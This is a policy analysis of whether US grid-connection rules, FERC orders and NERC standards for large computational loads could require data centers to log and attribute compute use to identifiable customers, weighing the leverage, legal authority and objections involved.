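# Logging and attributing data-center compute use as a condition of grid connection

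## What would it mean to log compute use as a condition of grid connection?

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest now planned would each draw more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big power station. To draw that power from the public network, the company behind the site needs a grid connection, which consists of permission to take a stated amount of power and the lines, transformers and switchgear that deliver it. The term in US rules is interconnection. Connections have become scarce. In March 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 410 gigawatts of new load waiting in its queue, and nearly 88% of the projects were data centers, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026). Developers will abandon many of those projects, but the rest still have to wait.

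Grid connections are scarce, which gives leverage to whoever grants them. A regulator could use that leverage to require that a data center record who uses its compute, and that someone be able to trace the recorded use to identifiable people or organizations. No regulator appears to have adopted such a rule. Compute here means processing capacity, which can be measured in arithmetic operations or in hours of use of accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models.

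### How a data center gets its power

Thomas and Matevosyan reviewed US practice for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit that brings together the power industry's technical experts. They divide the connection process into seven phases, though only a minority of places have all seven. The developer first talks to the utility about size, site and timing. It then files an application with a deposit, stating how much power it wants, where, and how demand will grow. The application includes electrical diagrams and models of the equipment. The utility screens the request for obvious obstacles. Engineers then conduct a system impact study to work out whether the new load would overload lines or upset voltages, and what upgrades would prevent this. A facilities study turns the results into detailed designs. The parties sign a connection agreement covering cost, schedule and operating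 duties. After construction and testing, the utility energizes the site.

*Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) reports that one utility, American Transmission Company, expects planning and studies for a grid connection to take 6 to 18 months, and any construction to extend a line to take another 18 to 60 months. A data center takes two to three years to develop, so a developer can easily end up with a finished building and no electricity.

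The utility owns the local wires, runs most of the studies and deals with the customer. In much of the country, a regional grid operator also oversees the high-voltage network across many utilities' territories. PJM, the operator that comes up most often, covers all or part of 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Even in PJM, a request to physically connect a data center goes to the local transmission owner, and PJM studies the effect on the wider system.

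The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. In June 2026 it told all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large loads, meaning customers big enough to need their own grid study. Its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests a threshold of 50 megawatts (MW) and a limit of 60 to 90 days for the studies. In that order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large loads and over the studies that precede it. It left the states to decide the terms of retail sales, who may sell power to a data center, and matters of siting and construction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become binding in the US once FERC approves them. As of June 2026 data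 centers did not have to register with NERC, so none of its standards applied to them directly, though it was drafting some that would.

The division between federal and state authority is still in dispute. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, partly because the rules for curtailing them intruded on state jurisdiction, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM then proposed in November to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

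State regulation matters most for the customer's contract. Kahrl and Frick note that most large loads are retail customers, and that if the utility is regulated, a tariff under state supervision often governs the contract. Minnesota's utility commission says in its fact sheet *Electric Service Agreements* that such a contract sets out a large customer's electrical needs and how the utility will meet them. Much of the rest of the contract concerns money. Utilities and commissions want to recover the cost of serving these customers and avoid building for demand that never arrives, according to a guide for New Mexico's regulators by the consultancy Synapse (2026). AEP Ohio's data center tariff is a fairly strict example. *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026) lists its main terms: a 12-year commitment, a minimum bill based on 85% of demand, a financial sponsor who co-signs,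 and a right for the utility to suspend service if the customer materially overuses its allotment. None of these terms concerns what the computers do or for whom they do it.

### Who stands between the meter and a computation

A hypothetical site has a 100 MW grid connection. A property company owns the land and the building. A second company, the site operator, runs the power and cooling equipment and signs the contract with the utility. The site operator's two tenants are a bank, which takes 10 MW for its own servers, and a cloud provider, which takes the other 90 MW for accelerators. If each accelerator accounts for 2 kW, including its share of networking and cooling, the cloud provider can run 45,000.

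The cloud provider rents 2,000 accelerators for three months to a reseller, a company that buys capacity in bulk and sells it by the hour. A small software firm rents 500 of the accelerators from the reseller for a weekend to train a model for a client in another country. That client is the end user, the organization the computation is ultimately for.

Each company knows only its own customers. The utility knows the site operator's name, credit and meter readings. The weekend's training adds 1 MW to a total of about 100 MW, and nobody at the utility could pick it out or say whose it was. The site operator knows the bank and the cloud provider. The cloud provider knows the reseller's account and which machines that account held. The reseller knows the software firm, or at least an email address and a payment card, and only the software firm knows the client.

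So the utility's contract names only the first party in a chain of five or six. A co-signature like the one AEP Ohio requires would add the name of whoever guarantees the site operator's debts, but it would not help the utility trace the chain to the chips.

An AI developer may own a site, run it and train its own models there, in which case the utility's customer is also the end user. A compute-use log would still show how much compute the developer had used and when, but it would hardly be needed to identify the user. The rule would add the most information at sites with many tenants and customers, where the utility's own customer knows least about the end users.

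### Three things that "logging access" can mean

Proposals about data center security often call for "logging access", which can mean keeping at least three different kinds of record. The table shows what each might contain for the same minute at the hypothetical site.

| Record | Entry at 02:14 on Saturday | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control-system access log | A cooling vendor's technician signs in remotely to the building-management system | Who was in a position to change the site's power, cooling or load |
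| Physical entry record | A badge opens the door to the cloud provider's hall | Who could have touched the machines |
| Compute-use log | The reseller's account starts a job on 500 accelerators | Which account used which accelerators, when and how much |

The records cannot replace one another. The site operator could keep complete control-system and entry logs without knowing that the software firm existed, and the cloud provider could account for every accelerator-hour without detecting an intruder in the cooling controls.

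Grid regulators have an obvious reason to require control-system logs. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that software can make tens of thousands of GPUs drop or resume a gigawatt-scale load in a fraction of a second, and that an attacker inside the load-management system could do this on purpose. IFP's proposal therefore covers vendor and remote access to systems that affect the grid, but not the identity of customers who rent the chips.

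The separation is not perfect, because a customer can also change the load just by using the capacity it has paid for. If the cloud provider in the example halted all its work at once, the load would drop by up to 90 MW without any break-in. But to cope with that, a grid operator needs only the size and speed of the swing, which electrical measurements supply, and not the end user's name. A rule on compute-use logs would have to rest mainly on some other purpose, such as finding out who is training powerful models or whether a hostile government is renting American chips.

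Attribution means linking a logged account to a real person or organization. An account number is only a start, because the link depends on someone having checked the customer's identity.

### What any such rule would have to settle

The first difficulty is deciding who keeps the log. The regulator has leverage over the company that wants the connection, here the site operator, but the site operator has no record of jobs on its tenants' machines. Either the duty must be passed down through each lease and contract, from site operator to cloud provider to reseller and so on, or the law must bind the cloud provider directly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) takes the direct route, listing mandatory reporting of training compute by cloud providers and AI developers as a policy option. That option does not depend on grid connection, which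 raises the question of what a connection condition would add.

A minimal log entry would hold an account, a set of accelerators, a start time, an end time and a quantity. The software firm's weekend would be logged as 500 accelerators for 48 hours, or 24,000 accelerator-hours. A more intrusive rule might also require the kind of work the job involved. The drafters must also choose a threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing, largely to protect privacy, but any cutoff can leave out customers further down the chain. If only customers with 1,000 accelerators or more had to appear, the log would show the reseller and omit the software firm. The drafters must also define a user. When a company runs a chatbot on rented chips, the end user might be the company or each person who types in a question, and the second definition would make the log a register of the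 public.

How long to keep records depends partly on cost and partly on purpose. Records kept for a few months would help with an intrusion noticed quickly, but they would be gone by the time an investigator wanted to know who had trained a model that first caused trouble two years after training. The duty to keep records would have to last much longer than any one record, since a connection contract may run for 12 years while tenants and their customers change.

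People's opinion of the rule would probably depend most on who may read the log. The company that made the records could keep them until a court ordered their release, the regulator could receive periodic totals, or a security agency could have continuous access. The utility is a poor candidate because it has no use for the information and would become one more place from which customers' secrets could leak.

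Refusing or delaying a connection is a penalty that a regulator can apply only before the site is energized, when there is no compute use to log. It could judge only a logging plan during the application, and perhaps a test of the logging system at commissioning. The regulator may also find it hard to refuse a connection. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC denied a complaint in March 2026 from PJM's market monitor, who wanted it to rule that PJM may turn away large loads it cannot reliably serve. If a grid operator's right to refuse those customers is unsettled, a right to refuse customers for not meeting logging requirements would need an explicit legal basis.

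Once the site is running, the remaining sanctions are fines and disconnection. Fines are more practical, and breaches of NERC's binding standards already carry penalties. Disconnection has some precedent, since AEP Ohio can suspend service to a customer that draws too much electricity. But the utility can measure that breach at its own meter, and suspending service ends it. Disconnecting the invented site because the reseller had kept bad records would also cut off the bank.

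Finally, the condition could apply to every new large connection or only to those that want to connect faster. A utility normally gives a retail customer firm service, which means that it plans to meet the customer's demand at all hours and builds whatever capacity that takes. Reformers want a faster lane for curtailable loads, which are sites that agree to cut their draw when the grid is short of power. IFP would attach its security conditions only to that lane and leave other sites under the ordinary tariff. A compute-logging rule could take the same form. Developers would then accept logging in exchange for a faster connection, which is easier to defend because those who disliked the terms could decline them and wait. But a company with something to hide would be the most likely to decline. Under a universal condition, developers could avoid logging only through more expensive options,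 such as generating their own power or building abroad. Neither version would necessarily cover sites already running. FERC intends its current reforms to be prospective and to leave existing commercial arrangements undisturbed, and a logging rule on the same model would apply only to new connections.

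## Why use the grid connection, and who has proposed it?

The case for attaching conditions to a grid connection rests on four claims, all roughly true: developers are short of power, they cannot hide a large site from the utility, regulators already review such sites, and developers would give up a lot to connect sooner. These claims explain why a developer would comply with a logging rule, but not why a grid regulator should want to know who uses the chips.

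### The leverage

The queues for grid connection keep growing. Texas had a queue of 438 GW in June, according to Walton (2026), *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. By August the governor was citing about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Virginia utility Dominion had about 70 GW of requests in February, nearly three times its record peak, and American Electric Power had about 190 GW in May, according to the Institute for Progress. The requests have also overwhelmed the people who review them. ERCOT had built its review process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

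Much of this demand will never appear. Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, reported that the chief executive of the power producer Vistra called the queues "overstated across the country" and blamed speculation by developers. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), which comes from an investment site, says that Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had 293 GW of data center requests at the end of September but submitted only 45 GW of load to the state's new vetting process. Even so, 45 GW is about 135% of the highest demand Oncor has ever carried, so the serious projects alone are enough to make connections scarce.

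A developer cannot connect a 100 MW site to the grid in secret, because the application includes its location and size and somebody has to build a substation. The site is also a convenient place to enforce a rule because the building cannot move, whereas a customer who rents chips can switch providers in an afternoon.

A rough calculation helps in judging the fourth claim, about the value of speed. The cloud provider in the earlier example has 45,000 accelerators. Connecting a year sooner would give it about 394 million more accelerator-hours, which would bring in nearly $790 million if every chip were rented at an assumed $2 an hour. That overstates the gain, since the provider would also have to pay for power and could perhaps have put its chips elsewhere in the meantime. But even a tenth of that sum, about $79 million, would pay for a lot of record-keeping.

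Developers can also get connected sooner by agreeing to curtail their power use. In comments filed with FERC in November 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) cited a Duke University estimate that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new load, with little expansion, if the new customers accepted an average curtailment of 0.25% a year. For a site that runs constantly, this amounts to about 22 hours' worth of electricity. Dominion had warned that new connections in Northern Virginia could take up to seven years. A developer facing that wait would probably accept that curtailment, and might accept other conditions too.

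### Texas has already used it

Texas is a recent example of a government using the grid connection to demand information. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center going through the connection process, and said they would refuse any project that failed to meet their requirements, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use, and the Office of the Texas Governor (2026) wrote to the two bodies that this failure made the audit necessary.

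The questions cover more than electrical engineering. Abbott asked regulators to look at ownership, public incentives, water needs, on-site generation, cooling and effects on local communities, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Under the procedure in ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*, someone with authority to bind the developer must swear to the developer's answers, and the utility must also submit a sworn statement. ERCOT then decides the project's final classification.

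This is good evidence that a regulator can make disclosure a condition of connection and that developers will tolerate it, but it is weaker evidence that the same would work for compute-use logging. The topics that Data Center Frontier lists concern the site and its owner, not the tenants or what they run. The survey that began the dispute had a basis in state law, and a demand for customer records would need its own. A compute-use log would also need checking for as long as the site ran, whereas a developer can answer questions about ownership or cooling once, before the site opens.

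The audit also made ERCOT miss its August 7 deadline for classifying the first batch of projects, and the utility commission had to approve a revised schedule. A condition meant to exploit developers' impatience to connect can easily lengthen the wait for all of them, including those with nothing to hide.

### Why grid regulators worry about data centers

A regulator that wants to impose security conditions on a site needs a reason connected with the grid, and one such reason is that data centers can cut their power use very suddenly. GPUs can stop almost at once, while the heavy, slow equipment in an aluminum smelter takes time to change its consumption. Supply and demand on the grid must balance from moment to moment, so a sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage, and large enough swings can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

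On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid in the eastern United States. NERC's *Incident Review* traces the event to a failed lightning arrestor on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many of the data centers had protection systems that counted such disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected this way and stayed off for hours. Operators had to lower the voltage, but the grid suffered no serious harm.

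A loss of similar size followed in Virginia in February 2025. A much larger one, the largest PJM had ever seen, came on July 22, 2026. According to PJM's preliminary account, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 in the morning, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup generators. The resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two losses combined. Operators cut generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30.

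All these losses followed faults on the grid, and none involved an attack. In the two cases with a published explanation, the data centers' equipment did what its owners had set it to do. The obvious remedy is to change those settings so that sites stay connected through a short disturbance, which engineers call ride-through. PJM is considering such requirements and expects NERC to include them in its standards in 2027. A log of who had signed in to the control systems would not have prevented the losses, though it might have helped investigators rule out an intruder.

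The events do show how much load can disappear at once, which is what an attacker would care about. The Institute for Progress described two possible attacks in its 2025 comments. An intruder in a site's load-management system could repeatedly start and stop a gigawatt-scale job, or could deliberately trigger the protective response that caused the July 2024 load loss. NERC had already warned that a hostile party controlling a single site larger than 1 GW could affect the grid's reliability. These scenarios are plausible extrapolations from accidents, but the comments do not cite a case of such an attack.

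### The Institute for Progress proposal

The proposal grew out of a federal attempt to speed up grid connections. In October 2025, Secretary of Energy Chris Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for large loads and sent it 14 principles. The seventh would speed up studies for loads that agree to curtailment. The fourteenth suggested that NERC review its reliability standards to see whether it needed new ones.

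The Institute for Progress supported the principles but thought the last of them too weak. In comments from November 2025, it asked FERC to create a category in which large data centers must register, direct NERC to write mandatory physical and cyber security standards for that category, and make compliance a precondition for the faster lane. The comments do not mention logging. A practical difficulty was that the condition depended largely on standards NERC had not yet written.

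To deal with this, the think tank proposed interim controls that would apply at once, in a 2026 paper written shortly before FERC acted in June. It estimated that binding NERC obligations were unlikely to take effect before 2028, and argued that AI was making attackers more capable much faster than that. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and declined to release to the general public. In Cooling Tower, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model has to disrupt a simulated power plant in seven steps. The best model in March had averaged 1.4 steps, and in May a version of Mythos completed all seven in 3 of 10 attempts. The think tank concedes that this does not prove such a model could break into a well-defended plant or data center.

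A site that wanted the faster lane would need at least the following:

- an inventory of the control equipment that can affect the grid, and of its communication links
- separation between the office network, the AI workloads and the control systems
- authenticated and encrypted communications for the controls, where technically feasible
- multi-factor authentication, logging and strict limits for vendors and anyone else with remote access
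- procedures for finding and patching software flaws in the control systems
- controls on changes to protection settings, load-management software and backup generation, and on any repurposing of the computing load
- prompt notice to the grid operator or transmission company of any cyber incident that could affect the load
- physical protection for substations, relay panels and similar equipment that the customer owns
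- attestation by a third party before the site receives power, and periodically afterwards

Logging takes up half a line in this list and would produce only a record of access to the control systems. The paper does not address who rents the chips, and a regulator could not learn this from any of the nine controls. Separating AI workloads from control systems would, if anything, keep customers' activity out of the records an outside assessor needs to see.

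The words about repurposing the computing load come closest to addressing what the machines do. A site that switched from answering users' questions to training large models could have a very different pattern of demand, which would matter to the grid operator. But the site operator could document such a change without naming any customers.

The requirement for outside attestation matters more for a future logging rule than the logging requirement itself. Periodic attestation would give a regulator grounds to act if the site operator grew careless after the connection. It would also spare the utility from inspecting computer systems it does not understand. A rule on compute-use logs could also require outside attestation, although an assessor who can check physical security, such as whether a door has a lock, may not be able to confirm that a customer list is complete.

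The paper presumes that sites outside the faster lane would come under NERC's standards once those exist. That is a fair bargain but an odd security policy until then, because a gigawatt site that waited its turn can lose its load as suddenly as one that connected sooner.

### Does the grid reason reach tenants?

The Institute for Progress is concerned with intruders, but tenants with a right to use the system can also disrupt the load, and ordinary computing can already do so by accident. The 2026 paper cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that power can swing by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second when a large group of GPUs pauses together, for instance to save its progress. Some operators run calculations they don't need, just to keep the power draw steady.

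A tenant might also disturb the grid on purpose. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that a legitimate tenant's workload alone could disturb a local power grid. The evidence for grid-scale effects comes from simulation, and the physical tests covered only GPUs and solar inverters.

If that is right, a grid regulator has a limited interest in who a data center's tenants are. The first defense would be engineering, such as batteries that absorb sudden swings regardless of who causes them or why. Knowing the tenant's identity becomes useful after a disturbance, when an investigator wants to know which account held a large block of accelerators at the time. For that purpose, the cloud provider would need to keep short-term records of its biggest customers and produce them after an incident.

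Such records would count as compute-use logs, but they would contain much less than most advocates of compute governance would want. A grid regulator could probably ignore the software firm in the earlier example, which drew only 1 MW, even if the model it trained turned out to be dangerous. A bank running harmless calculations on 50 MW of its own machines would matter to the grid but hardly at all to anyone worried about AI. The grid rationale therefore supports logging by size of load and keeping the records for months, but not identifying the end user or the kind of work, or keeping records for years.

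Texas may be taking a different approach to the question of who uses data centers. Its utility commission and ERCOT have recommended extending the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, a state law aimed at hostile foreign access to critical infrastructure, to large data centers. The stated aim is to stop foreign actors from using the sites to threaten the grid, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. Whether the extension would affect a foreign company that only rents chips depends on how legislators write it. If it did, site operators would need to know who their tenants' customers were, which might lead to a logging duty even if no one intended it.

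### Objections from industry and utilities

Data center companies, utilities and grid operators have mostly been arguing about other conditions, such as who waits, who pays and who decides, but several of their objections would also apply to compute-use logging.

One objection is that a grid operator should not be able to turn customers away. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, asked FERC to dismiss the market monitor's complaint about PJM's power to turn away large loads, according to Particle News. Companies that resisted being refused over a shortage of electricity would be unlikely to accept being refused over customer records. The Institute for Progress's proposal partly answers this objection, because its conditions govern access to a faster service and the operator would not need the power to refuse ordinary service. A logging rule could be defended in the same way only if it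 was optional.

Developers are likely to object most strongly to delay. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues that PJM's plan to review loads and power plants jointly will slow connections across the region. The missed deadline in Texas suggests that additional checks could do the same. A regulator could limit the delay by having assessors work during construction, which often takes years, and by leaving the test of any compute-use log until tenants have moved in.

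There is also a dispute over who should run the process. PJM (2025), in comments to FERC on the same docket, expected much argument over jurisdiction and said it would be a significant development if FERC no longer let local utilities administer load connections. A uniform federal condition would reduce the utilities' role. The Institute for Progress replies that FERC standardized the connection of large power plants in 2003 and can do the same for large loads. That precedent is reasonable for technical requirements, but it applies much less clearly to a requirement to name a data center's customers.

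Some in the industry would accept security rules, but only later. ERCOT suggested that NERC take up the protection of critical infrastructure in a second phase, after more basic matters such as data sharing and electrical protection. The Institute for Progress answers that the threat is too urgent to leave to a second phase. It also argues that existing security standards do not make new ones redundant, because NERC found in its own review that most of the technology used to run the grid falls outside the stricter levels of those standards. Both replies are persuasive about control systems, but they do little to support the case for compute-use logs.

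The hardest objection to answer is that the burden would fall on the data center's customers. A developer that accepts the Institute for Progress's controls discloses facts about its own equipment, staff and vendors in return for faster service. Under a compute-use rule, it would disclose facts about its customers, who benefit less from the faster service and may care a great deal about secrecy. They could take their business to a site that had waited in the ordinary queue and kept no such records. A cloud provider might then decide that connecting a year earlier was less valuable than it had seemed.

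## What do grid rules already require, and could regulators add compute logs?

US regulators spent 2026 drafting federal grid rules for data centers. The drafts would require sites to record and report a great deal about their electricity use, but not whose computations they run. A grid regulator would find it hard to add that requirement because its legal powers concern electricity. It could much more easily require control-system access logs, which the drafts also omit.

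### FERC's orders to the grid operators

FERC's June orders to the six regional grid operators concern their tariffs, which are the published prices and rules for their service. FERC wanted reforms in five areas: how operators study requests from large loads, who pays for grid upgrades, how to treat data centers built next to power plants, what service to offer customers who can reduce their demand, and how to study a new power plant together with a large load nearby.

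The information FERC has in mind is mostly electrical. It suggested PJM might need applicants to describe the load and disclose any similar request pending for the same customer, which would help clear duplicates from the queue. For sites already running, FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not require hourly demand forecasts or live readings of power draw. It also raised the possibility of sensors fast enough to catch swings that ordinary equipment misses, and of equipment that would let PJM disconnect a site remotely in an emergency.

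PJM would get most of this from utilities. The utility that supplies a data center normally buys the transmission service, so PJM's tariff places its duties on the utility. A compute-logging duty in the tariff would therefore start with the utility, which is one step further from the end user than the site operator is.

The operators originally had 60 days to answer, and FERC was willing to grant pauses of up to 90 days to those preparing new rules. PJM answered in November with a one-year joint study of loads and power plants, much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested for studying a large load. Howland reported that other operators concentrated on flexible loads, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency. None of those subjects would lead an operator to ask for a data center's customer list.

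### NERC's standards for computational loads

FERC dealt with reliability separately. In July, its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for what the industry calls computational loads. These are sites that mainly house computing equipment, whether for AI, ordinary software or cryptocurrency mining. NERC had already planned to file by that date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. FERC also expected NERC to submit by that date its rules on who must register, and it asked for a plan for a second phase of standards by March 1, 2027.

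NERC narrowed its registration proposal between April and August. On April 1 it proposed to cover sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts (kV) if they held more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). After receiving comments, NERC (2026) revised the proposal and divided the companies it would register into Computational Load Owners and Computational Load Operators. By August the threshold had risen to 50 MW at 100 kV, according to Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026).

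A threshold that suits the grid can be far too high for tracking AI development. If each accelerator accounts for 2 kW, as in the earlier example, a site drawing 49 MW could run 24,500 of them without registering, for a total of about 53 million accelerator-hours in three months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported using about 2.8 million accelerator-hours to train V3, one of the strongest open models of late 2024. The unregistered site could have trained that model about 19 times in those three months.

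At the hypothetical 100 MW site, the registration requirement would probably also not cover the cloud provider, which knows most about the computing but neither owns nor operates the building. The site operator would register as the Computational Load Operator, and either it or the property company would be the owner, depending on who maintains the site.

NERC (2026) opened three draft standards for comment in August. The table follows Meier's summary of them.

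| Draft standard | What the site would have to provide | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Electrical models, protection settings, the share of computing equipment and its expected use or behavior | How the site would probably respond to a disturbance |
| CLO-002 | Whatever data the grid operator needs for planning and monitoring | How much power the site is drawing and expects to draw |
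| CLO-003 | Recordings from its transformers and circuit breakers | What the site did electrically during a disturbance |

CLO-001 comes closest to requiring information about compute. It would require grid planners to collect, among other things, the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of the computing equipment. This is useful to planners because training models and answering users' questions produce different patterns of electricity demand.

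An entry such as "mostly AI training" would probably be enough for that purpose. It would be a forecast with no accounts or accelerator-hours, and the owner would have to update it at least every 13 months and after any major change to the site. But at a site full of rented machines, somebody would have to ask the tenants what they planned to run. That would set a small precedent for a grid rule that requires a site operator to find out about its tenants' computing.

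CLO-002 leaves more to grid operators' judgment, since each operator would write its own list of the data it needs. An operator might ask for advance notice of very large training jobs, but it would struggle to justify asking whose jobs they were, because the draft limits the list to information necessary for running the grid.

CLO-003 is the only one of the three that requires continuous logging, and it covers electrical equipment. Instruments at the main transformer would record voltage and current on each of the three phases, and others would record when circuit breakers opened or closed. After an event like July's loss of load in Virginia, engineers could use these records to work out when a site dropped off the grid and what voltage it had experienced, but not which account had been using the accelerators.

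A later standard may come closer to that. Meier reported that NERC's working group on large loads planned to seek one requiring sites to report unexpected behavior and investigate its root cause. If a tenant's job caused the behavior, the site operator would need the cloud provider's records to finish the investigation. The standard could create a demand for compute-use logs without mentioning them, but only for jobs big enough to disturb the grid.

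The standards are nearly complete but not yet binding. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that in mid-October they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline, and that PJM filed a separate one that month. PJM had been drafting its own ride-through rules, and its *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026) uses the same 50 MW and 100 kV figures as NERC. Meier advised companies to prepare for NERC's standards to start applying in 2027, somewhat earlier than the Institute for Progress had expected.

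### Security and tenants are missing

None of the three drafts sets cybersecurity requirements. The working group referred its plans for a security standard and a white paper to NERC's Security Working Group. The new federal standards therefore don't currently include the access logs that the Institute for Progress wants. NERC could add them in the second phase, and its March work plan may show whether it intends to.

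The drafts contain no request for tenants' names either, and none of the follow-up work Meier described concerns them. PJM has proposed a central registry of large loads, which sounds closer to a list of users. The June version (PJM, 2026) would publish each load's location, size, starting date, point of delivery and responsible utility. Sites of 50 MW or more would have to register before opening, and those already open would have until March 2027.

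By August PJM had made the registry more detailed and less public. It would cover planned growth, backup generation and any new power supply the customer brought, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. State regulators, utilities, PJM's market monitor and FERC could consult it under confidentiality rules, while the public would see only totals. Neither version has a field for tenants or chip use.

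According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the US Department of Energy supported tracking large projects continuously to learn whether they had opened, shrunk or been canceled, so that the right customers would pay for new power plants. Even a complete and accurate registry built for that purpose could show the hypothetical site as a single 100 MW load.

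The June version does allow for "additional details as necessary", and PJM already has broad rights to ask for data. One clause in its operating agreement obliges local utilities to supply "customer tracking" information. That clause covers data needed to run PJM's own agreements, and the customers a utility tracks are the ones it bills for electricity. The clause therefore probably doesn't extend to compute-use logs, though a lawyer could argue otherwise.

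The rest of PJM's plan quickly raised questions of authority. PJM originally wanted the power to order cuts in large loads, but it dropped this in June because several parties doubted its jurisdiction and it feared long litigation. It offered the registry instead. In August it proposed mandatory cuts again, for new large loads that had not brought enough generating capacity. FERC rejected most of that package in October, objecting to both the intrusion on state jurisdiction and apparent discrimination, as Howland reported. FERC undoubtedly has some authority over electricity, the subject of those rules, but a demand for customer records would be further from its usual business.

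### What federal law would allow

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility or grid operator files its proposed rates and rules with FERC, which decides whether they are just and reasonable and free of undue discrimination. PJM could therefore propose a logging condition without waiting for an order. Under section 206, FERC can change an existing rule on its own initiative or after a complaint, but only once someone has shown that the rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory.

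That burden can defeat a complaint about a serious problem. FERC denied the market monitor's complaint about PJM's power to turn away large loads because the monitor had not proved its case under section 206, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). RTO Insider reported that FERC still acknowledged the monitor had raised "very important issues". To impose compute-use logs by this route, FERC would have to find that a tariff without them was unjust or unreasonable. It has been willing to reason that way about missing telemetry, because an operator needs to see the load to manage the grid.

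Section 215, which covers NERC's reliability standards, lets FERC order NERC to address a subject, then approve the resulting standard or send it back. The section applies to all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, which is roughly the high-voltage network and the power plants needed to keep it stable. A large data center is a user, so NERC can bind it without going through the utility. The section also applies in most of Texas, where FERC has little authority over rates. Standards apply for the life of the site, so NERC could still enforce a logging duty after the site had opened.

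Sections 205 and 206 cover the terms of wholesale sales and interstate transmission, and also practices that affect the rates. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), known as EPSA, the Supreme Court limited FERC's authority over practices to those that directly affect wholesale rates. Without that limit, the Court observed, FERC might claim power over the markets for steel, fuel and labor, which all affect electricity prices to some degree. The case concerned a FERC rule that set what wholesale markets must pay customers for cutting their consumption. Power producers objected that this amounted to regulating retail sales, which the Act leaves to the states. The Court upheld the rule, finding that the payments easily met the test because they help to set the wholesale price.

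In an older case, *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups had asked FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the companies it regulated, relying partly on its duty to serve the public interest. The Supreme Court held that "public interest" was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and took its meaning from the statute's purpose, which was mainly to secure plentiful supplies of electricity and gas at reasonable prices. The commission could not ban discrimination as such, but when deciding what companies could charge their customers, it could consider the costs that discrimination created, such as back pay and lost government contracts.

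Control-system access logs fall well within these limits. Section 215 expressly covers protection against cyberattacks, so FERC could order NERC to write a standard requiring site operators to record who signs in to the systems that control their load. Lawyers would probably argue about which systems are essential to the grid and whether a standard could cover equipment inside a customer's building, but the purpose would be sound. Section 205 could support requiring the same logs as a condition of faster connection for a curtailable load, because a grid operator that relies on a site to cut its demand has a good reason to ask who can interfere with the controls.

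Compute-use logs have a much weaker connection to rates. The amount of power that data centers will need affects wholesale prices, and PJM forecasts that they will account for about 30 of the 32 GW of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. But the utility already measures the electricity they use. A supporter could argue that the logs would improve forecasts by also showing how much of the rented capacity was busy, but forecasters could get that from anonymous totals. The wholesale price would be the same whether the software firm in the earlier example was working for a hospital or a foreign intelligence agency.

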